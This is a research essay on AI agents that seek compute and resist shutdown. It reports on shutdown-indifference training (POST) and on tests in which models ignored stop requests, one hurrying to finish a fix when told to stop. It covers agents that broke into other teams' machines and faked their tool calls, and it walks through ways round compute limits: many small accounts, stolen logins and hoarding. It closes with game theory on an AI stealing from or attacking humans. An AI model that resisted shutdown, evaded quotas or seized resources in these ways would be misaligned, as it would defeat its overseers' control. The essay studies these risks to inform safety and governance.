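A fixed time limit avoids some of this loss. The researcher David Dalrymple has proposed utility functions that make an agent prefer to shut down after a set period. Such an agent could value Monday's and Thursday's results equally while caring about nothing after Friday. It could still save computing resources on Monday for Thursday, but it would have no reason to keep a login for the following week.

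A deadline can also encourage an agent to take more machines at once. A search that needs 300 chip-hours can run on three chips if the agent has 100 hours, but needs 30 chips if it has only ten. The deadline discourages the agent from collecting chips if doing so is slow. But if the agent has already found a login that gives it access to another team's machines, a short deadline could give it a stronger reason to take them, even while reducing the reserve it keeps.

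### Indifference to shutdown

Developers could try to make the agent indifferent to being shut down without changing its time horizon. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways of doing this. One, proposed by Stuart Armstrong, is to add a correcting term to the agent's utility function so that shutting down and continuing always have the same expected utility.

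In Saklakov's example with a 1 per cent shutdown risk, seizing control was worth 99 periods of reward, about twice as much as obeying, if the agent lost only the period the attempt took. If the correcting term made up for everything the agent would lose in a shutdown, obeying would be worth 100 periods, so seizing control would leave the agent worse off even without further losses.

The same correction could encourage an agent to save compute, even though it removes the motive to protect a reserve from the operators. If an undecided agent in the two-project example has a 60 per cent chance of being shut down before it learns the answer, holding its compute is normally worth 39.6, less than the 50 it would get by committing. With the correcting term, holding is worth 99 whatever the shutdown risk, so the agent should hold.

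Giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down would remove much of its reason to save, but such an agent is difficult to use. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that it would shut down immediately if it could. Some designs therefore require the agent to do useful work before it can shut down, which gives it a reason to want any resources that would help it finish sooner.

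The approach with the most experimental work behind it trains agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, while still preferring better results to worse ones in runs of the same length. Its name is POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some further conditions imply a property called Neutrality+. If options $X$ and $Y$ could lead to the same set $T$ of running times, the agent chooses $X$ whenever

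$$\sum_{t\in T}U_t(X)>\sum_{t\in T}U_t(Y),$$

where $U_t(X)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the agent runs for time $t$. The probabilities of the running times do not appear, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. According to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, this should keep it from spending resources to resist shutdown.

An AI system could still save resources for its task. Suppose the agent in the two-project example thinks it is equally likely to run for any number of periods from one to ten. Committing yields 50 however long it runs. Holding yields nothing if it runs for one period and 99 otherwise, an average of 89.1, so the agent holds its compute. It would do the same even if the chance of running for only one period were 49 per cent.

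To train for POST, Cullen and colleagues have the agent repeat the same task and reduce the reward when it keeps choosing the same running time. On attempt $i$, the reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ is

$$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}\,\frac{c}{m},$$

where $\lambda$ is now a constant between 0 and 1, $a$ counts earlier choices of this running time, $k$ is the number of running times available, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect in that time. With two running times and $\lambda$ at 0.9, suppose the agent has chosen the long run in eight of its first ten attempts. On the next attempt, it multiplies its reward by about 0.73 if it chooses the long run and 1.37 if it chooses the short one. Since it can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose at random and then collect as much as possible.

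The latest version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run with an average probability of 99.5 per cent, and Llama with 78.9 per cent. After training, both probabilities were close to 50 per cent. In a different test, each model could delay shutdown by accepting a lower score for every possible running time. Training reduced the average probability of doing so from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama.

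An agent that fully satisfied the theory would never give anything up to delay shutdown, so these models are still far from the target. The researchers measured the probabilities the models gave to labelled answers, which is a much simpler setting than a long task with real machines. Llama became less likely to delay shutdown even when delaying it would have improved its results, so it may have learned a cruder rule than the researchers intended.

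### Is the loss of usefulness worth it?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that POST makes agents sacrifice too much. He describes a gridworld in which an agent gets two moves, or five if it presses a button, and can collect more coins with five. A POST agent chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer one offers. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off with the money. That person ignores how not paying affects their chance of going to jail, just as the agent ignores how the button affects how long it runs.

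Thornley replies that real environments are uncertain, so most options leave some chance of every possible running time. The agent would then behave like someone who works hard but believes they can't change when they will die. That could make it useful for many tasks, but it might not renew the lease on a server it needs to finish a week-long search if renewing took anything away from the work. Its operators could renew the lease themselves. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested how well such agents perform when being useful includes running long enough to finish.

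Thorstad also questions whether the sacrifice is necessary. Thornley has proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the results of staying on will try to prevent shutdown. Thorstad objects that this leaves out what the agent learns when someone asks it to stop. His dog would rather eat something it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. An AI system that cared about people could treat an urgent request as evidence that continuing would be harmful. This is a good argument against assuming that every capable agent will resist shutdown. But developers want indifference mainly as a safeguard in case agents turn out not to care what people want, and a request would give those agents much less reason to stop.

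### Passing the work to another agent

An agent could also stay within its own limits by having another agent acquire resources for it. If it started a helper that would work only on the proof, the helper's machines might add little to the first agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. AUP could then fail to penalize most of the acquisition. The total can also be large even if each agent wants only a limited amount, since ten agents that each stop at six units of compute hold 60 between them.

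In the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of POST concedes that a POST agent would create helpers if doing so improved results for every running time. The defender argues that exact copies would also be indifferent to shutdown, while making a capable helper that wasn't would probably require training, and the agent would then have to get that helper to share its goals. The agent would also not use resources to hide its helpers from people trying to shut it down. This answer is less reassuring if the agent can rent another developer's model, which may already be capable and not have been trained to be indifferent to shutdown.

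### Checking what the training produced

All of these designs depend on training having the intended effect in situations outside those it covered. Thornley has suggested that POST may be easier to instil than full alignment with human preferences because developers can observe exactly how long each run lasts and reward it accurately. Accurate rewards do not guarantee, however, that the resulting disposition will carry over to new situations.

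*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad finds this implausible, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Recent tests suggest that behaviour carries over from one setting to another, but unevenly.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of coding tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent in conversations with real developers. One model, Qwen 3.8 27B, failed to comply 0.9 per cent of the time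 on the coding tasks but 11.7 per cent on the command-line tasks, so a developer who tested it only on the coding tasks would have greatly underestimated its failure rate on the others.

The models rarely gave reasons that suggest a desire to survive. They often doubted that the request to stop was genuine, put the task first or said they had almost finished. One request told the agent to stop because it had used 95 per cent of its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process. Kimi K3 replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." It treated the order to stop as a reason to hurry, and making a model indifferent to how long it runs would not necessarily change that.

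In most cases, agents failed to comply more often without the signature check. Claude Fable 5's failure rate on the command-line tasks, for example, rose from zero to 23 per cent. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones. Obedience to shutdown requests is therefore a poor measure of success unless the agent can also tell who is making them.

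These tests don't measure what an agent saves. An experimenter could measure this by giving an agent credits that carry over, varying the risk of shutdown, and letting the agent pay to move the credits out of its operators' reach. If training had made the agent indifferent to shutdown, it might still save credits for a later task, but it should not pay to keep itself running. If it paid to protect the credits even when a shutdown would not affect them, that would suggest another motive that the training had not removed.

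## Limits on access to compute

Even if training gives an agent a reason to collect computing power, people can still stop it from getting much. Compute governance covers the rules and technical measures that monitor or limit who can obtain and use computing capacity. Governments designed most of the existing rules to control companies and rival states. An AI agent differs from both because it may need very few chips, may use someone else's account, and has no nationality.

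### Why chips are easier to control than code

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases the case for governing compute on four properties. Large-scale AI work is detectable, because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Owners can exclude people from physical hardware, whereas a copied model or algorithm is very hard to take back. Anyone with access to the records can count the chips and the hours they were used. A handful of firms dominate several steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, so a government that wants to know who is building advanced AI, or to influence who can, can focus on those firms.

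An agent with a modest task can escape notice much more easily. The proof-searching system could get its 1,000 hours of chip time from 750 chips running for 80 minutes, or from one chip running for six weeks. One Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, draws less power than a kettle. Remote users are also harder to exclude, because the owner of a machine has to identify their job before switching it off.

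An agent seeking more computing power would usually encounter its developer's systems first, then a cloud provider's. Agreements between states and controls built into chips apply earlier in the supply chain. The table shows the state of these limits in early December 2026.

| Limit | Who checks what | What triggers action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas, spending limits, human approval | The developer checks hours and money per task | A request above the limit | Voluntary |
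| Logs of what agents run | The developer checks which agent started each job | A job that matches no assigned task | Voluntary |
| Customer checks | Chip exporters and data centres check who owns a customer | Large-scale access for companies from China and other listed countries | US law since November 2026 |
| Reports of unusual use | The cloud provider checks patterns of use | The provider's own suspicion | US bill; reporting would be voluntary |
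| Agent identifiers | The cloud provider checks who answers for an agent | A missing or cancelled identifier | Proposed |
| Location verification | Nvidia and the US Commerce Department check where chips are | A chip away from its approved site | Announced by Nvidia; US bill close to passing |
| Usage limits in hardware | A licensing body checks how much a chip has run | An expired licence | Proposed |
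| Caps on clusters | International inspectors check sites and training runs | An undeclared cluster or an oversized run | Proposed |

### Inside the developer

A quota is the simplest of these limits. The laboratory's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, does not start another job once the agent has used its 1,000 hours. This works whatever the agent's reason for wanting more. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with agents trained in a game with twice as many chests as keys. When the game had twice as many keys as chests, the agents still collected all the keys, although they could use only half of them. A cap on keys would have limited how many they collected, even if no one knew why they collected the extra ones.

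A compute quota has to apply to the whole task, including any helpers the agent starts. If each agent had its own quota of 1,000 hours, an agent with nine helpers could use 10,000 hours. A spending limit should cover purchases from outside providers, and it has to block payments, because a warning email leaves the machines running. Neither limit covers money that the agent has earned and keeps somewhere else.

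Human approval allows an agent with a good reason to exceed its quota. It also affects how attractive the alternatives are. In the earlier example, breaking into another team's machines gave the system a 0.63 chance of finding a proof, and leaving them alone gave it 0.6. If staff grant a fraction $a$ of its requests, asking gives it

$$0.6+0.1a,$$

which is better than breaking in only if $a$ is above 0.3. A laboratory that rejects nearly every request therefore gives an agent that cares only about the proof a reason to go around the process. Better detection would remove this reason. If operators catch more than about 14 per cent of break-ins, the system does better to leave the machines alone even if it has no chance of approval.

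Detection depends on logs that the agent cannot edit. Agents in the July incident faked some of their tool calls, so an agent's own account of its work is unreliable. Records from the scheduler, the network (whose records exposed ROME) and the billing system are better, but someone has to read them promptly. According to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the first agents got online.

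OpenAI then promised stricter network restrictions, more isolated test environments, stronger access controls and better monitoring. These commitments are voluntary and general, and Avcioglu reports no limit on computing power among them. The measures might still have prevented much of the July incident, in which the agents sought access more than computing power.

The law limits a finished model's access to computing power only indirectly. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires its developer to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight.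 New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The thresholds in these laws are based on the computing power used to train a model, and none of the three limits how much the finished model may use.

### At the cloud provider

An agent that can't get more machines from its developer might rent them. The closest thing to a legal limit on renting is a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that handles export controls. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping chips. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

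A US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country on a list that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s.

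*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre screens its customers, including who owns them. If the centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. The bureau's rule also applies to chips already in place. A data centre that starts using them to provide restricted access needs authorisation, and one that was already doing so has 90 days from the effective date to get a licence. An earlier US rule, published in the Federal Register, made similar screening of remote users a condition of selling certain chips to China.

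The new rule may not survive intact. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services. According to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, the House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

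Even if the rule stands, it is poorly suited to controlling agents because it depends on the customer's nationality, not on what the chips are used to run. An American laboratory's agent could rent 1,000 chips abroad with the laboratory's credit card without triggering the end-use licence requirement, while a Chinese company running ordinary software on the same chips would trigger it. The rule would help mainly indirectly, because providers that keep better records of their customers could later apply other tests to them.

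A test based on behaviour would be more relevant. In June 2026, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). The bill is about adversaries, but a provider could look for similar signs that an AI agent was acting without permission. For example, a customer that normally uses ten chips on weekdays might suddenly use 200 at the weekend, from a new address.

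Identifiers for AI agents would let the provider see more directly who is responsible. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed attaching identifiers to running AI systems. The laboratory's agent could carry a signed credential listing its developer, the person responsible for it, its task and its quota. A provider could then count everything the agent and its helpers rented toward that person's total, and the laboratory could cancel the credential if something went wrong.

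An agent that wants to avoid a limit has no reason to present its identifier. It could pose as a person to rent machines, and the provider might not be able to tell. Identifiers work as a limit only if providers refuse service to anyone who shows neither a valid identifier nor proof of being a real person. The November rule doesn't require this, and agent identifiers are still only a proposal.

### In the chip

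Location verification would let a chipmaker or an official check that a chip is where its owner says it is. In one version, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a fifth of a millisecond must come from within about 20 miles of the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip look further away. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that 20 miles is about the best accuracy available. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

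On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software runs on the servers and sends Nvidia data about the chips without changing anything, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). For the two newest generations of chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Customers would use the results in government audits. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that the company will also inspect sites in person. Nvidia has not given a start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not disclosed any penalties.

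The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced chips that leave the United States. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the act got the last approval it needed to go into the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not done so by early December.

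The Chip Security Act is less strict than its reputation. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee approved in March, which allows several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, reads it as requiring only one of them. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to impose that requirement, and more advanced mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman objects that periodic audits give owners time to move incriminating hardware, and she argues that inspectors should sometimes arrive at short notice. Her criticism is fair, and the Commerce Department could act on it without new legislation.

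People have disagreed about whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia's November announcement is stronger evidence that at least the basic kind of tracking is feasible.

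Usage limits would go further. A chip could count the operations it performs and stop, or slow down, when its licence runs out. If licences lasted for 1,000 hours, an agent that took over a chip could use it for at most 1,000 hours before a person had to renew the licence. This remains a proposal. The Chip Security Act does not require remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

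Such a system would also create a valuable secret, because whoever held the key that signs licences could keep any chip running or let it stop. The agents at OpenAI had already used leftover keys, so a licensing body would have to assume that agents might look for its key too.

### Between states

A country that controls its own chips may still worry that an AI agent or a rival's laboratory will use chips elsewhere. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about uncontrolled AI, published a draft international agreement to stop developing more capable systems. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it.

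The two caps support each other. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, a cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 750, the threshold in the American rule, would need 39 days.

These caps would constrain an agent that wants to run programs much less than a company that wants to train a new model. Sixteen H100s could supply the proof-searching system's 1,000 hours in less than three days. They also have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. An agent of that size could run a copy of itself on a cluster that nobody had to declare.

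No state has adopted the draft. Existing measures are national, and most concern trade. For example, according to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Disclosure would help inspectors find large sites if an agreement ever needed enforcing.

### When the agent already has the chips

An agent that misuses computing power its developer gave it passes every external check, because the customer is who it claims to be, the chips are in the right place, and the cluster may be well within any cap. ROME diverted chips that already belonged to its training project, so a quota on the project's total would not have caught it either.

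The developer can catch this kind of misuse by comparing the chips' activity with the agent's assigned work. Mining cryptocurrency probably leaves a different pattern of memory use and network traffic from training a model, and a list of permitted network addresses could block the connection to a mining service. Misuse that resembles the assigned work is much harder to spot. If the proof-searching system spent 100 of its hours improving its own search program for some later task, its activity might look the same as ordinary research. The laboratory would have to ask what each job was for and check whether the output matched the stated purpose.

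### Many small accounts

Suppose a cloud provider reviews any account that uses more than 100 chip-hours a week. An agent that wants 1,000 hours could avoid review by opening 11 accounts and using 91 hours on each. If the provider also checks accounts at random, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being checked that week, there is a 43 per cent chance that it will check at least one of the 11. Checking one account helps only if the reviewer can then find the others, perhaps through a shared payment card or identical code.

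Identity checks make each extra account harder to get, but their effect depends on the agent's task. In the earlier table, raising the cost of each unit of compute a hundredfold cut what an agent with an easy proof would take by only about half, but it stopped an agent with a hard proof from taking any. Identity checks should therefore discourage an agent most when it needs many accounts.

If the agent spreads its accounts across several providers, none of them sees the total. The November rule partly addresses this for foreign companies by adding up their access across data centres that share workloads. To extend this to agents, providers would have to compare customer records and match them by identifier or verified name. The agent could still pay people to open accounts, or rent through a company, which raises questions about who may own a company.

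### Stolen and private hardware

An agent that steals a login avoids the identity check, because the account's owner has already passed it. The agent that took over a customer's container on Modal in July was in the same position. Unauthorised use would show up only as a change in the account's activity or on the customer's next bill. At $3 per chip-hour, 1,000 hours would add $3,000, which a small firm would notice but a company that spends millions a month might not.

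Smuggled chips are a different problem because they have been moved. Location verification could reveal the move if the chip supports it and the new owner leaves the software running. If the owner removes the software, the chip stops confirming its location, and somebody has to treat that as a warning and investigate. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would require reports to the Commerce Department when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is still where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering.

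Informers may be more useful than sensors for detecting chip smuggling. Under the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, people who reported smuggling could receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed the bill, which then went to the House. The sponsor's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, so export controls have not reliably kept chips from the buyers they are meant to exclude.

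These limits don't apply to someone who legally owns a few chips in the United States and lets an agent use them. The chips aren't exported or rented from a cloud provider, and even the draft agreement wouldn't require the owner to declare fewer than 16 H100s. The owner can unplug the machines but may not want to. Anyone trying to stop such an agent would have to control how it gets copied onto the machines, for instance by protecting the model's files.

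### Limits that encourage hoarding

An agent that expects tighter restrictions next year may want to keep the compute it has and secure more chips or long contracts now. Falling prices normally make money a better reserve than chips, but a ban announced a year in advance could easily make chips the better one.

Developers can prevent most stockpiling by capping how much compute an agent may hold, as well as how much it may use, and by making its future allowance predictable. This is harder for governments because companies need notice of new rules, and an agent with money and little supervision could use that notice to acquire compute before the rules take effect.

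### Privacy, cost and control

Watching what agents do with computing power also means watching the people who use them. A log detailed enough to expose misuse could reveal a company's unpublished research, and identity checks give more firms access to passports and ownership records. The measures need very different amounts of information. A location check needs only a chip's identity and how long it took to reply. Billing records already show how many hours each customer uses. Catching an agent with many small accounts would require the most intrusive proposal, comparing customers across providers. Providers could limit the intrusion by sharing names only when a customer's total use passes a threshold, but someone would still have to add up that use across providers.

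The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. The office also expects the cost to private firms to be below $214 million a year, but this estimate leaves out what exporters would spend on the security mechanisms themselves, because by law the office does not count conditions attached to export licences as mandates.

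Lost sales could cost far more. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the chip bills with a 1998 law that put satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He also notes that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite case is a good warning that buyers may look elsewhere. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence against tracking, because the United States was already restricting chip sales to China, which would increase demand for Huawei's chips whether or not anyone tracked Nvidia's. If customers did switch, American rules would cover a smaller share of the chips that an agent could rent.

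Governing AI chips is practical because few companies make them, but that concentration would also let a small number of officials and executives decide who can use advanced AI. Nvidia already makes some of these decisions. According to ABP Live, the company has indicated that it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. ZDNet Korea reports that the Chip Security Act would let the commerce secretary waive some of the act's rules, which would make favouritism possible.

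The danger varies greatly between measures. A chip that only reports its location gives its maker much less power than one that needs a licence to keep working. Quotas inside a laboratory give outsiders no new power. Where a remote shut-off seems necessary, several organisations could each hold part of the key, so none could trigger the shut-off alone. This would also make it harder for an agent to seize control by breaking into one of them.

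The most important objection in the long run may be that AI systems need less and less computing power to do the same work. If the requirement halved every year, a task that takes 750 chips today would take 16 in about five and a half years. Governments could lower their thresholds, but they would then have to inspect many more sites, eventually including ordinary offices. The draft agreement tries to avoid this by also restricting research that would make AI more efficient, but this restriction would be hard to enforce and would stop a lot of useful work.

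Better software can lead an agent to acquire either more or less compute, depending on how much each unit costs it. If the software of the agent with the hard proof became 100 times as efficient, the agent would stop at 94 units instead of 2,793 at a cost of 0.0001 per unit, but would take 28 instead of none at a cost of 0.01. A level of difficulty that once kept the agent from acquiring any compute would then only reduce the amount, so its developer would also need to set a quota and lower it as the software improved.

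## Property rights, sanctions and bargains with AI systems

A quota limits how much compute an agent can take, but an agent that gets around the quota still gains from whatever it takes. Several economists, lawyers and AI safety researchers want to change what the agent stands to gain or lose, mainly by letting AI systems own property. An AI that can lawfully keep what it earns has less reason to seize resources before its operators shut it down, and it has property that a court can take away.

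Threatening to delete an agent won't deter it from trying to seize control if it owns nothing and its developer will delete it anyway. In the earlier example, an agent that was certain to be replaced still preferred its assigned work to a 10 per cent chance of control, because the work was worth a fifth as much to it as control. Lawful earnings could make work worth that much, but only if the agent expects to keep them. Suppose control is worth 100 to the agent and the earnings are worth 20. If the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the developer will confiscate the earnings, their expected value falls to 8, which is less than the 10 it expects from a 10 per cent chance of control.

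### When a stronger party holds back

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson studies how far such incentives could restrain an AI much stronger than people. He imagines a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. He then weakens the people's position in four steps.

In the mildest case, people can still punish the AI. It chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and they choose whether to respond. Its payoffs rank as

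$$S_a > E_a > -P_a,$$

where $S_a$ is the payoff from stealing without punishment, $E_a$ the payoff from trading, and $-P_a$ the payoff from stealing and being punished, for example by fines or cuts to its electricity and compute. An AI that expects punishment will therefore trade. It should expect punishment only if punishing costs people less than the theft does, because otherwise they would do better to let it go.

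Thompson assumes that punishment always works when people choose it. If it might fail, an AI with payoffs of 10 for stealing unpunished, 1 for trading and −20 for being punished would trade only if the chance of punishment were above 30 per cent. People may also have no reason to punish small thefts. If they lose 4 from each theft and would lose 5 by punishing it, they let every theft pass and lose 400 over a hundred thefts. Thompson accepts this, as societies accept some crime, but it would let an AI accumulate a lot in small amounts unless people punished many thefts at once.

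Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The local AI then has a reason to "skim", taking only enough that people stay. Suppose stealing everything brings it 10 now but only 2 in each later period, because people have left, while skimming brings 6 every period. The AI skims if

$$\delta(S_a-s_a)\ \ge\ S_a-T_a,$$

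where $\delta$ is its discount factor, $T_a$ is the 6 from skimming and $s_a$ is the 2. Here $\delta$ must be at least 0.5. The threat to leave also requires a rival that really does take less, which Thompson assumes. If the rivals collude, people have nowhere better to go.

A single AI with no rivals faces the same inequality for a different reason. If it takes everything, people have little reason to produce more, so its later income falls. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in its subjects' output, and concludes that a patient AI would tax people instead of plundering them. He expects such an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

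Even a patient AI may steal if it can reinvest what it takes. Suppose an AI cares only about its total resources in the distant future, and stealing gives it 4 more today than taxing would, but 4 less in every later period. If its resources more than double each period, the early gain grows to exceed all the later losses combined, so the AI does better by stealing however patient it is. A high risk of losing its position also makes stealing the better choice. With the same payoffs and a discount factor of 0.99, this happens once the risk exceeds about 49.5 per cent per period.

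In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no interest in later output. He adapts a model of how producers in precolonial west central Africa dealt with bandits. People produce only what they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more of something, such as zinc, it has to pay in advance, and people work off the debt. If trade is worth 6 to the AI and leaving people alone is worth 3, it pays as long as it values a benefit after the wait at least half as much as the same benefit now (a discount factor of at least 0.5). People would not need to organise a strike, since nobody gains by producing a surplus that the AI will steal.

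Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can neither credibly punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is short-sighted. Avoiding that outcome can still leave people very badly off. He acknowledges that a patient AI might enslave people, and argues only that it would have reason to keep them healthy and productive.

### If the AI does not need human labour

Most of these restraints depend on the AI losing income when people leave or stop working. If robots can run the mines, the mines keep producing without people, and after stealing everything the AI still gets 8 in each later period instead of 2. Taxing brings 6 every period, while stealing brings 10 and then 8, so stealing is better however patient the AI is. The three failures no longer have to occur together, because even a far-sighted AI would take everything if people couldn't punish it.

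Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI and thinks it would have little reason to steal. This doesn't follow, because an AI that doesn't need human miners may still want the mine, just as the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model takes resources from a region it doesn't care about. Thompson also suggests that people could pay such an AI to limit harms like pollution, but they would need something it wanted and could not take.

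His main defence is comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better than people at mining, it may gain more by spending its time on other work. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops this argument with the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that wants to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so it can use all its chips for the search.

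Hiring people benefits an AI only if they don't use much of whatever the AI is short of. Suppose maintaining a server takes the AI one chip-hour and one kilowatt-hour of electricity, while keeping a person alive long enough to do the job takes 20 kilowatt-hours. If a chip-hour is worth $3 and a kilowatt-hour 10 cents, the AI can hire someone for as little as $2 instead of spending $3.10. But if a shortage raises electricity to $1 per kilowatt-hour, a worker costs at least $20, while the AI can do the job itself for $4. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

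Comparative advantage shows that the AI does better by trading with people than by leaving them idle, but not that it does better by trading than by taking the land and power stations they depend on. Whether taking them would be better for the AI depends on what it could do with them and how much people could make it lose by fighting back.

### A right to own and trade

Salib and Goldstein study AI systems in the range where those losses still matter, strong enough to threaten people but not to defeat them safely. Under present law, they point out, an AI is its owner's property. A company has good reason to delete an AI that shares 40 per cent of its goals if it can replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and the AI has good reason to resist. They represent the conflict with these payoffs:

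| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack here means an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans could be as simple as shutting the AI down. The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma because each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Both therefore attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked.

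A treaty between humans and AIs would not remove the risk that one side attacks the other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce the treaty. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them, as corporations can. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain that small. They oppose giving AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or have comprehensive privacy.

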